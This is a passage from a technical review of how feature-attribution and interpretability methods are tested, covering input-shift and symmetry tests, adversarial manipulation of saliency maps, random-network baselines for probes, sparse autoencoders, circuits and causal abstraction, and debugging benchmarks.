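Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, using a fully connected network with three 1,024-unit layers and a copy adjusted for the other encoding. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. The gradient and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for the two networks. The maps changed for gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and a version of LRP that implicitly uses a zero baseline. Integrated gradients with a black baseline passed. PatternAttribution also passed, because it relies on the covariance of the data, which doesn't change when a constant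 is added. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method whose maps it averaged.

Guided backpropagation passes this test despite its trouble with the later layers. An edge detector would also pass, because adding the same number to every pixel does not change the differences between neighbouring pixels.

The black baseline only works for even shifts. It is a uniform picture filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, so if m is itself a picture, such as a checkerboard, the baseline doesn't cancel it and the checkerboard shows up in the map. Kindermans and colleagues used this to make a drawing of a cat appear as the explanation of a digit. For a chosen input x and a desired map s, they set

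m = s / (∂f/∂x) − x

with the division done entry by entry. The shifted input is then s divided by the gradient, and multiplying it by the gradient gives s. To give the pixel in the example a score of 10, we would choose m = 4.5. The input becomes 5, the bias becomes −9, the output is still 1, and gradient times input is 10.

They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline, but not in those from PatternAttribution. Anyone would notice a cat, but they point out that a similar distortion in a model of sound or text could be very hard to spot.

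### Black in one encoding, white in the other

Defenders of integrated gradients can reply that the two runs compare the image with different baselines, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. In the one-unit example, a black pixel gives an output of 0, a grey pixel gives 1, and a white pixel gives 2. The grey pixel raises the output by 1 compared with black and lowers it by 1 compared with white, so both scores are correct.

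*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) similarly objects that, in the test, the black baseline moves with the data but the zero baseline does not. When Tan moved the zero baseline by the same amount as the pixels, the original explanation returned.

Tan also reports that this remedy fails for an uneven shift in the shape of a cross, but the algebra contradicts that. If the baseline and the input both move by the same vector m, so does the whole path between them. The adjusted network has the same gradients along the new path as the original network has along the old one, so integrated gradients returns the same scores for any m. Tan's argument relies on curves that cover only baselines with the same value at every pixel, and a baseline moved by a cross-shaped shift no longer has this property.

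Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, develop the general idea that an attribution explains a prediction in contrast to some reference. In their example, a moving company's model recommends only men who are good lifters. If a recommended applicant is compared with a woman who isn't a good lifter, being male and lifting well each get half the credit. If he is compared with a man who isn't a good lifter, lifting gets all of it. If we average over a pool of applicants in which nine out of ten are men and half are good lifters, being male gets 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45, but none of these three attributions is the only correct one.

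This is a good defence of integrated gradients when the user names the baseline by what it means ("compared with black") and the programmer looks up the right number. It is a weaker defence of gradient times input, which doesn't show a baseline, so the choice of encoding sets one without the user knowing.

Not every feature has a value that means "absent". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes a medical model with blood sugar among its features. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients would give blood sugar no importance for a patient whose level was zero, even though that level would be fatal. The article compares several alternative baselines for images, including a blurred copy of the image and random noise, and finds drawbacks in each. For example, using the blurred copy gives more importance to pixels that differ from their neighbours.

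Kindermans and colleagues accept that a reasonable baseline depends on the domain and the task. They add that normalizing the data before computing the explanation would cancel this shift, but not every possible transformation.

The test is convincing because the two networks agree on every picture. Other changes of representation are harder to judge. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) finds that classifiers using different measures of distance between data points can have different explanations even when they perform similarly. But these classifiers can disagree about individual cases, so some of the difference between their explanations may be warranted.

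### Testing with symmetries

An input shift requires a change to the network. Crabbé and van der Schaar leave the network unchanged and apply transformations that it already ignores, like the time shifts of a heartbeat described at the start. Their transformations form a symmetry group, a set that includes doing nothing, an inverse for each member, and the result of applying any two members in turn. The shifts of a recording with 187 time steps form such a group if the end wraps round to the beginning.

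For a group G and a similarity measure s, their two scores are

Inv(x) = average over g in G of s(E(gx), E(x))

Equiv(x) = average over g in G of s(E(gx), gE(x))

and a perfect method scores 1 on whichever of them suits its type of explanation. For example, let f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which ignores cyclic shifts, and take the input (1, 2, 0). With a baseline of (1, 0, 0), integrated gradients returns (0, 2, 0).

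| Shift to the right | Explanation of the shifted input | Shifted explanation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (−1, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | 0.82 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 0) | 0.71 |

The equivariance score is the average, 0.84. With a baseline of zero it would be 1.

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove what each family of methods guarantees for a model that is exactly invariant:

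| Explanation | Desired behaviour | When it is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Equivariant | For reorderings, rotations and reflections |
| Integrated gradients | Equivariant | If the symmetry only reorders the features and leaves the baseline unchanged |
| Replacing one feature at a time with its baseline value | Equivariant | Under the same conditions |
| Influential training examples, computed from the loss | Invariant | Always |
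| Similar training examples, computed from a layer's output | Invariant | If that layer's output is invariant |
| Concepts detected in a layer's output | Invariant | If that layer's output is invariant |

The restriction to reorderings matters for data such as coordinates in space. Let f(x) = ½(x₁² + x₂²), which depends only on the distance from the origin. At (1, 1), integrated gradients with a zero baseline returns (0.5, 0.5). A quarter turn moves the point to (−1, 1) and would turn the explanation into (−0.5, 0.5), which adds up to 0. But the output is still 1, so a method that satisfies completeness has to return scores that add up to 1. It can't be equivariant to this rotation. (Turning a photograph by 90 degrees only moves its pixels around, so this conflict doesn't arise.)

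They then measured the scores on real data:

| Data | Symmetry | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | Shifts in time | 1,000 |
| Molecules (the Mutagenicity data set) | Order in which the atoms are listed | 433 |
| 3D objects as clouds of 1,000 points | Order of the points | 1,000 |
| Film reviews | Order of the words | 500 |
| Fashion MNIST | Shifts of the picture | 500 |
| CIFAR100 and STL10 photographs | Rotations and reflections | 500 each |

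Testing every possible order of a molecule's atoms would take far too long, so the experiments used 50 random orders for each molecule and point cloud. The results matched the proofs. Gradient Shap and Feature Permutation failed because of their random baselines. In one case, the classifier gave a picture of a T-shirt and a transformed copy exactly the same probability, but the two Gradient Shap maps didn't correspond.

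The photograph classifiers were only approximately invariant, and the equivariance of their attributions dropped substantially. During training, the predictions stayed almost invariant while the gradient lost its equivariance. A tiny ripple in the output, like the one in the earlier discussion of recourse, is enough to cause this. It is less clear here that the methods are at fault, because if a network relies on different evidence when a picture is turned, a faithful map should show it. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) therefore trains the network to rely on corresponding evidence in the original and transformed pictures, rather than repairing the explanation afterwards.

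Equivariance also differs from stability under small input changes. On 1,000 electrocardiograms, the correlation between the equivariance score and a standard measure of sensitivity to such changes ranged from −0.62 for integrated gradients to −0.23 for feature ablation. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that a user should measure both.

### Adding an invariance by averaging

A user can give a method an invariance that it lacks by averaging its explanations over the group:

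E_inv(x) = average over g in G of E(gx)

If we transform x first, the same explanations enter the average in a different order, so the result doesn't change. Crabbé and van der Schaar tried this averaging with detectors that look for a human concept, such as a type of abnormal heartbeat, inside a network. Invariance rose steadily with the number of transformations in the average and was perfect when the average included all of them. Here the average is the share of the transformed versions in which the detector finds the concept. They still prefer methods that are invariant by design, and advise averaging only if the model itself is invariant.

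This formula would ruin a saliency map. Averaging an equivariant map over all shifts gives every pixel the same score, since each part of the map visits every position. The remedy is to undo each shift before averaging:

E_eq(x) = average over g in G of g⁻¹E(gx)

For the three-feature example, this averaging gives (0.67, 1.67, −0.33), the same result as integrated gradients with a baseline of one third for every feature. *DAVE* (2026) applies a filter of this kind to vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of patches. It keeps the part of the map that moves with the picture under small transformations, which suppresses patterns that come from the architecture.

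Shortening the output of a perfectly equivariant method for display can break its symmetry. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, looked at 25 molecules that each contain two interchangeable nitro groups. Integrated gradients correctly gave the two groups equal scores. But researchers usually report only the highest-scoring bonds, and in 6 of the 25 molecules the top ten included exactly one of the groups. Which one depended on the order in which the bonds were stored. Of the 4,337 molecules in the Mutagenicity data set, 93.4% have some symmetry of this sort.

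Xu and colleagues prove that when no minimal explanation is symmetric, a report can't give a single answer, be minimal and respect the symmetry at the same time. They suggest giving up minimality and listing all the equivalent bonds together, which added 0.43 bonds per molecule on average.

### Rewriting the map through the input

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, changed the map without touching the network or using a symmetry. They took two random ImageNet pictures, say a dog and a cat, and searched for a barely visible change to the dog picture that would give it the cat's map. The search minimized

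‖E(x′) − E_target‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

where x′ is the altered picture and γ sets how strongly to penalize a change in the output.

They attacked six methods on VGG-16, using 100 pictures for each method: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. In every case, the maps came to resemble their targets closely. The network's label stayed the same for every picture, and the median change in its output vector was around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other architectures and on CIFAR-10. Three of the methods it manipulated (the gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution) had passed the input-shift test.

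For example, let f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), which a ReLU network can compute as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The gradient is (1, 0) at (1.001, 1) and (0, 1) at (1, 1.001). The output is 1.001 at both points, but all the credit moves from the first feature to the second. ReLU networks are made of linear pieces, and the gradient can change abruptly when a small step crosses from one piece to another.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on this for smooth networks. If an attacker moves along a surface on which the output is constant, the change in the gradient's direction is at most the largest curvature of the surface times the distance travelled. This suggests replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve when computing the explanation:

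softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

A smaller β gives a gentler bend. With β = 1, the gradient in the example is very close to (0.5, 0.5) at both points. In their experiments, lowering β restored the original maps, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explanations were much less successful. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but took 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network. However, the map now describes a smoothed network, while the predictions still come from the original one.

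Sarpong and Commey summarize this research as showing that an attacker can make the change in the map arbitrarily large. That is too strong for the gradient of a fixed ReLU network, because the network has finitely many linear pieces and therefore finitely many gradients. But a limited change can still mislead, for example by replacing a dog's map with a cat's.

Whether this is a mismatch depends on the task question. Both gradients in the example are correct, because a tiny increase in the first feature raises the output at (1.001, 1) but not at (1, 1.001). They suit someone who wants to know the effect of tiny changes. But a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan supports a diagnosis would expect the same answer for two scans that look alike and get the same output.

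### Stable maps that are wrong

Some recent methods come with guarantees against manipulation. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) combines the results for many noisy copies of a picture and guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the certified map. But this doesn't show that the map is right. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a very stable map can still highlight a misleading region. The simplest way to make maps stable is to give every picture the same map. In the molecule experiments, breaking ties by storage order scored a perfect 1 for stability, even though its choice was arbitrary.

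*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) instead guarantees that the explanation reacts to certain attacks. It explains classifiers that vote over many random subsets of the features. If an attacker changes the predicted label by altering a limited number of features, the method provably ranks at least a certain number of those features among the highest-scoring. This is more useful to someone investigating an attack than a map that stays the same, because the reason for the label has changed.

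### When the user can correct for it

A missing invariance is a weaker reason to reject a method than a harmful one, because a rule that turns explanations into answers can still give the same answer for two different explanations.

Suppose a user sees a gradient times input score of −1 and wants to know whether making the pixel brighter would raise the output. If brightness runs from −1 to 0, the pixel's value is negative, so the weight must be positive and the answer is yes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the weight must be negative and the answer is no. A user who knows the encoding can answer correctly in both cases. If the user also knows that the pixel's value is −0.5 in the first encoding, they can calculate the weight as −1 / −0.5 = 2. The pixel's value in the second encoding is 0.5, so its score there is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

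This correction fails for white pixels, whose value in the shifted encoding is zero. Their score is zero whatever the weight, so knowing the encoding doesn't let us recover the weight. The score is invariant to the weights of these pixels, just as it is invariant to the weights of black pixels in the original encoding.

A user who doesn't know the encoding can't tell whether a score of −1 came from a weight of 2 and an input of −0.5, or from a weight of −2 and an input of 0.5. The explanation is the same in both cases but the answers differ, so the formal argument for rejection applies in full. A missing invariance is therefore harmless only to the extent that the user knows about the irrelevant variation or can average it out.

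Users can often allow for such reactions. A programmer can look up an encoding, a chemist can see that two nitro groups are interchangeable, and anyone can rerun a method that uses random baselines and average the results. The perturbations of Dombrowski and colleagues are harder to allow for, because they are nearly invisible and the attacker chooses them. A developer who debugs a network with her own photographs has little reason to worry about them. An auditor who relies on pictures from the company under investigation has good reason to reject an unsmoothed gradient map, since the company could have altered the pictures to control what the map shows.

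## Does the argument apply to methods that look inside a model?

A saliency map relates a model's output to its input, but researchers who study language models often look instead at activations, the numbers that each layer computes in between. The argument for rejecting a method applies to this work too, because it does not depend on what form an explanation takes. Researchers can also run the standard experiment, in which they replace the trained weights with random ones and check whether the result changes. But these methods usually return both a finding and a score for how well the finding fits the network, and most experiments with random networks have compared only the scores.

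### Four methods

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as whether a film review is positive, from the activations. If it predicts well on new examples, the activations contain information about that property.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. Each direction's strength in the sum is a number called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. There can be tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one from passages of text in which it is active.

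In circuit discovery, researchers look for a small part of the network, called a circuit, that reproduces some behaviour without the rest. They then try to work out what each unit in the circuit computes.

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a given simple algorithm. An alignment map specifies which part of the activations holds each of the algorithm's intermediate variables. To test a variable, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the activations for that variable from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The proportion of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. A popular technique, distributed alignment search, finds the map by training it. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that the network and the algorithm stay fixed during this search.

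### When only the score stays the same

Suppose a layer computes two numbers from the features x₁ and x₂, and a linear probe has to recover x₁ − x₂ from them. Three different layers might give:

| Activations | Weights of the probe | Error |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| (x₁, x₁ + x₂) | (2, −1) | 0 |
| (2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂) | (2, −3) | 0 |

If a layer's activations are Wx for an invertible matrix W and the property is w·x, a probe with weights (W⁻¹)ᵀw recovers the property exactly. A random square matrix is practically always invertible, so a probe on a layer with random weights gets the same perfect score as a probe on a trained layer, although the two probes have different weights.

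The explanation here is the probe, which is sensitive to W, and only its score is invariant. Randomizing the last layer, by contrast, leaves the guided backpropagation map the same, so in that case the explanation itself is invariant.

An unchanged score can still undermine a conclusion. Someone who concludes that training taught the network a property because the probe is accurate is using only the score. The score is then the whole of E(m), so the argument for rejection applies to that inference. It doesn't apply to someone who uses the probe's weights to find where one particular network stores the property.

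### Probes

The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for testing many regions at once found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

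In its first experiment, the paper trains linear probes to predict the sentiment of 1,000 film review sentences from each layer of BERT. It compares the trained network with 100 copies that have new random weights. Probes on every trained layer clearly beat guessing, but none of their results was statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. A random network probably does this well because it still gives each word its own list of numbers, and the random layers preserve enough of this for a probe to learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. Training may still have added something, since the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers and the sample was fairly small.

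For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. According to the paper, this does not show that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already in the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the words before the first layer), and random layers pass it on.

The third experiment probed Pythia-160m, a language model with 160 million parameters, for the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained embeddings. From the embeddings alone, the probe explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. In the final layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the random copies. Training the layers therefore contributed something about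 geography, but if the probe had been compared only with guessing, information already in the embeddings would have been attributed to the layers.

### Sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied Adebayo and colleagues' idea to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained the autoencoders on the activations for 100 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of ordinary text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as there were numbers in a list of activations, and it could use 32 of them at a time. The models came in five versions:

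| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized with embeddings | Random | Random |
| Re-randomized without embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | A new random list each time a token occurs | Trained |

In the two re-randomized versions, each random weight matrix had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it replaced. The control destroys any stable connection between a token and its activations, so descriptions of the control's latents should do no better than chance.

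To score the descriptions, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each latent. In the main test, called fuzzing, the same model is given the description and passages with certain tokens marked, and it judges whether the latent is active on the marked tokens. The score is the area under a curve of correct detections against false alarms, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

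For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. A related test, which requires only identifying which passages activate the latent, gave similar results. On measures of how accurately the autoencoder reproduces the activations, the trained and random versions were also broadly closer to each other than either was to the control. These patterns held when Heap and colleagues trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text, and when they varied the number of latents.

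The random versions did score lower in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, in which such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer language model from a random one. In another study they cite, of networks that play chess, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure after training. They suggest that language differs from chess because many of its concepts appear only rarely, which suits a method that finds rarely active directions.

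One standard measure is how much worse the network predicts text when the autoencoder's reproduction replaces its activations. This measure couldn't be compared because a random network predicts text very badly with or without the replacement.

The trained and random models differed most clearly in what their latents responded to. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activity over tokens, which is zero if the latent responds to a single token and rises as its activity spreads over more of them. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise consistently. Some latents in the random versions of the largest model were active only on "papers" or "trainers". Another responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. Llama missed this obvious pattern and described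 the latent as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In the trained model, one latent in layer 8 responded to phrases about economic development.

Entropy alone doesn't measure how abstract a latent is, because the control's latents had high entropy too. They responded to many tokens without any pattern that a description could capture. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many tokens and also had accurate descriptions.

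Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. They conclude that a high average score is insufficient evidence of complex, learned computation, and they recommend random baselines as a routine check. They also suggest that the autoencoders may be describing a random network correctly, since such a network still preserves simple structure in its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz plus noise, where z is a long list of concepts, nearly all of them zero at any time, and D compresses it into fewer dimensions. After a layer that multiplies by W, the activations are

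Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The same sparse list z generates them, with WD in place of D, so an autoencoder may recover z whatever W is. In small simulations, random networks with a ReLU layer also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results for language models.

The autoencoders for trained and random networks learned different latents, and entropy detected the difference, so these results don't establish an invariance of the latents. Similar scores are correct if the task is to determine whether the activations reveal which word is present, because they do in both networks. But the average score is unsuitable for deciding whether a network has learned abstract concepts. It is also an unreliable measure of the autoencoder itself. On the one-billion-parameter model, autoencoders with far fewer latents reproduced the activations much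 less accurately but got similar fuzzing scores.

### Circuits

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they counted the ways to assign every unit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. There were 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in total. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where either one fitted. They found 159 with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, which is a perfect fit, including at least one for each algorithm.

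Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, though only up to four gates. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

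Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. For one XOR network, the paper lists four formulas that fit, including

¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B) and ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)).

Both formulas use the same pairs of units. Where the first has a unit computing "A or B", the second has it computing "neither A nor B", so they are the same explanation with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such variants, but evidently some remained. Some explanations do disagree, though, because either of two units can be read as computing "A or B".

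Redundancy can produce this kind of ambiguity. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs "A or B". A circuit with only A or only B reproduces every output, so a search for the smallest circuit could return either. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the network's output to 1, which a circuit without A can't reproduce. The same test on B rules out a circuit without B, so both units matter.

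All of Méloux and colleagues' counts come from trained networks. For random networks, they report only that several explanations also exist when the network happens to compute a logic gate, and they give no numbers. This is weak evidence of a harmful invariance, because a circuit that reproduces the gate can be a correct explanation of an untrained network that computes it. The position paper lists circuit discovery among the methods that give plausible explanations for random networks, which is true only in this limited sense.

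The results for trained networks are more damaging. If two rival algorithms both get perfect scores on the same network, the scores can't be used to determine which one the network uses. Either the score fails to identify the algorithm, or the question of which algorithm the network uses has no single answer.

### Causal abstraction

The result of a causal abstraction test depends heavily on which alignment maps are allowed. Most researchers use linear maps because they hypothesize that networks store information along straight directions in activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some invertible map aligns the two, so without the restriction to linear maps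 the test can't show which algorithm the network uses.

The proof assumes that two different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from the activations, work out the value of the algorithm's variable and store it in one coordinate. If someone changes this coordinate, the map can translate the result back into activations that make the network give the output the algorithm prescribes. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each possible output. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text, and that the network has enough units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

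The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover random networks, which Sutter and colleagues tested by experiment. In their first task, a network receives four short lists of numbers and must decide whether the first two match and the last two match, or neither pair does. The most flexible maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% on a small network with random weights, for an algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. For an algorithm that copies the first list, accuracy was about 50% with every kind of map, even on trained networks. They attribute this lower accuracy to the maps' limited capacity, so a map that must exist in theory can still be hard to find.

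The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm determines whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the name. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest sizes learn the task. With non-linear maps, the alignment was perfect for random networks of every size. The 410-million-parameter model begins to master the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, including before the first step. A linear map fitted almost perfectly only when training was complete.

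The maps differ from one network to another, so here too part of the explanation is sensitive to the weights. But researchers usually want to know whether the network implements the algorithm. If they accept any map that fits, they will conclude that it does, both for a trained network that completes the sentences correctly and for a random one that cannot. Their conclusion is then invariant to a change that alters the correct answer, which is a mismatch in the strict sense.

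Restricting the maps to linear ones makes the test sensitive again, much as limiting the set of possible models restored the missing sign in the loan example. But it also assumes something about how networks store information, and the test can't confirm that assumption. Sutter and colleagues found the close match between the linear map's fit and the network's progress suggestive, but they could not turn this intuition into a formal justification. The linear map was sometimes more accurate than the network, so the map may have learned some of the task itself.

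Another check is to test the maps on new data. The non-linear maps worked on held-out sentences, but their accuracy was low when the sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training. This suggests that they had partly memorized the training names.

### A test against null models

The position paper proposes a general remedy. A researcher runs the same analysis on the network under study and on B null models, systems that lack the structure in question, and computes

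p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the trained network were another draw from the null models, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. With 20 null models, the chance that it ranks first is at most 1/21, or 0.048, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one null model does as well or better, p is 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 null models, the smallest possible p is 0.0099.

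Making many null models takes little compute, since the researcher only has to draw new weights and run the network. But the researcher must also repeat the analysis on each null model, which for a sparse autoencoder means training a new one. Five null models would be more realistic in that case, but with only five, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6.

Testing many layers also requires more null models. BERT has 12 layers, so a researcher who looks for an effect in any of them and applies the simplest correction for multiple tests needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12 in at least one layer, which takes at least 239 null models. Dead salmons can remain even after a comparison with fully random networks, although the position paper states that none can, because at a threshold of 0.05 up to one test in twenty will still give a false positive.

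A small p means that the score is unusual among the null models. Several incompatible circuits could all have such scores, so a small p also doesn't show that the explanation is right. The paper acknowledges this, calling the removal of dead salmons "a low bar", and then proposes a formal description of an interpretability task.

### Choosing the null model

Random weights are only one option. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several others and points out that they answer different questions, such as whether the information was already in the embeddings. For each null model in the table, what it keeps determines the question it can help with:

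| Null model | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| New random weights throughout | The architecture and the inputs | Would any network of this shape score as well? |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | The embeddings | Was the information already present in the embeddings? |
| New random weights in one block of layers | Everything the other blocks learned | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
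| Activations after a random rotation | The distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on individual units? |
| A partly trained copy | What the network learned early on | Did later training contribute? |
| Shuffled labels for the probe | The network and its activations | Are the activations related to the property at all? |

(The last row shuffles the labels that the probe has to predict. The label randomization test shuffles the labels that the network itself learns from.)

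Comparing a network m with a null model m′ amounts to requiring that the score differ between them. This is fair only if the answer to the task question also differs.

A linear probe's accuracy is invariant to rotating all the activations, because the probe can rotate its weights to match and make exactly the same predictions. A test that requires the accuracy to change under rotation would therefore reject every probe finding. This invariance isn't a fault if the question is whether a linear rule can read the property from the layer, because rotation doesn't change the answer. But rotation does change whether a single unit stores the property, so a probe's accuracy is the wrong evidence for that claim.

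A null model can also be too easy to beat. Any real relationship between the activations and the property, including one that a random network preserves from its input, can pass a test against shuffled labels, so passing that test doesn't support a claim about training.

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, faced this problem with physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to make their output satisfy an equation. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and compared each latent's activity over a grid of positions and times with physical quantities, such as the steepness of the solution. They computed these quantities from independent solutions. The network's output is a linear function of its last hidden layer, so quantities computed from that output would have matched the layer even if the network had learned the wrong physics.

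They considered a null model that shuffles a quantity's values across the grid points, and every quantity they tested scored more than five standard deviations above it. Shuffling turns a smooth surface into noise, and almost any two smooth surfaces resemble each other more than either resembles noise. With 4,000 test points, the correlation between a given surface and a shuffled one has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a correlation of only 0.08 is five standard deviations from zero. The test required sensitivity to smoothness, which an untrained network also provides.

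Patil and colleagues therefore used whole networks as null models. Five were untrained networks with the same architecture, and at least 15 were networks they had trained on other equations. The network being tested had to score above the 95th percentile of the null networks. (With 20 null networks, it can pass even if one of them scores higher, which would give a p of 0.095 under the position paper's formula.) In a network trained on the Burgers equation, which describes how a wave steepens into a shock, a linear probe on the last hidden layer recovered the equation's diffusion term with an R² of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect fit. R² was below 0.08 for 95% of the null networks.

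A better result than the untrained null networks shows that training made a difference, but training on any equation might have had the same effect. Supporting the claim that a network represents the terms of its own equation requires comparing it with the null networks that learned other equations.

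## Why is it hard to say which invariances a task requires?

Patil and colleagues knew which null networks to use because they had a precise claim to test, but few users start with one. The argument for rejecting a method needs a set M of possible models and a task question with a definite answer Q(m) for each of them. Together, these determine which changes an explanation has to respond to. But people usually describe a task by a name, such as "debugging", and one name can cover questions with opposite requirements.

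### Several tasks called debugging

Adebayo and colleagues listed debugging among the tasks for which a method that ignores the weights is useless. Two years later, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) divided debugging by the source of the bug: the training data, the model's weights, or the inputs the model receives after training. The paper tested 15 attribution methods on a convolutional network that distinguishes birds from dogs.

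For one data bug, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal in the picture, so it had learned to use the background. For each method, they compared the map for a whole picture with the map for its background alone, ignoring the area the animal covered. The SSIM was between 0.78 and 0.98, and they concluded that the methods can reveal this bug. Guided backpropagation scored 0.82 and the gradient 0.83. An edge detector would probably score well too, because most of the forest's edges are the same with or without a dog in front of it.

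For another data bug, they flipped 10% of the labels. They compared the map for a training picture with the map from a network that had learned the wrong label for that picture. The SSIM between the two maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so the maps are unlikely to help anyone find wrong labels. But it isn't obvious that the maps should differ. A network that has memorized "bird" for a picture of a dog may still use the dog to recognize the picture. If so, a map that highlights the dog in both cases correctly shows which pixels matter, even though it doesn't help anyone find the wrong label.

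Explanation methods that keep only positive contributions ignore the network's later layers, so they failed when the bug was an accidental reset of some of its weights. A method can therefore be unfit for one kind of debugging and acceptable for another.

Even "finding a spurious feature" can mean either confirming a suspected feature or discovering an unexpected one. According to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), explanations often help users with the first task but seem to work poorly for the second. A user who suspects that a model relies on the sky can check whether the map highlights it, but a user with no suspicion has to notice what is wrong among everything the map highlights.

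In the 2020 paper, 54 people also acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw predictions together with gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. The median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network and 2, 2 and 3 for the network that relied on backgrounds, so with integrated gradients the median was the same for both. People rejected a network trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong, so a map insensitive to that bug did them little harm.

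### Networks that compute the same function

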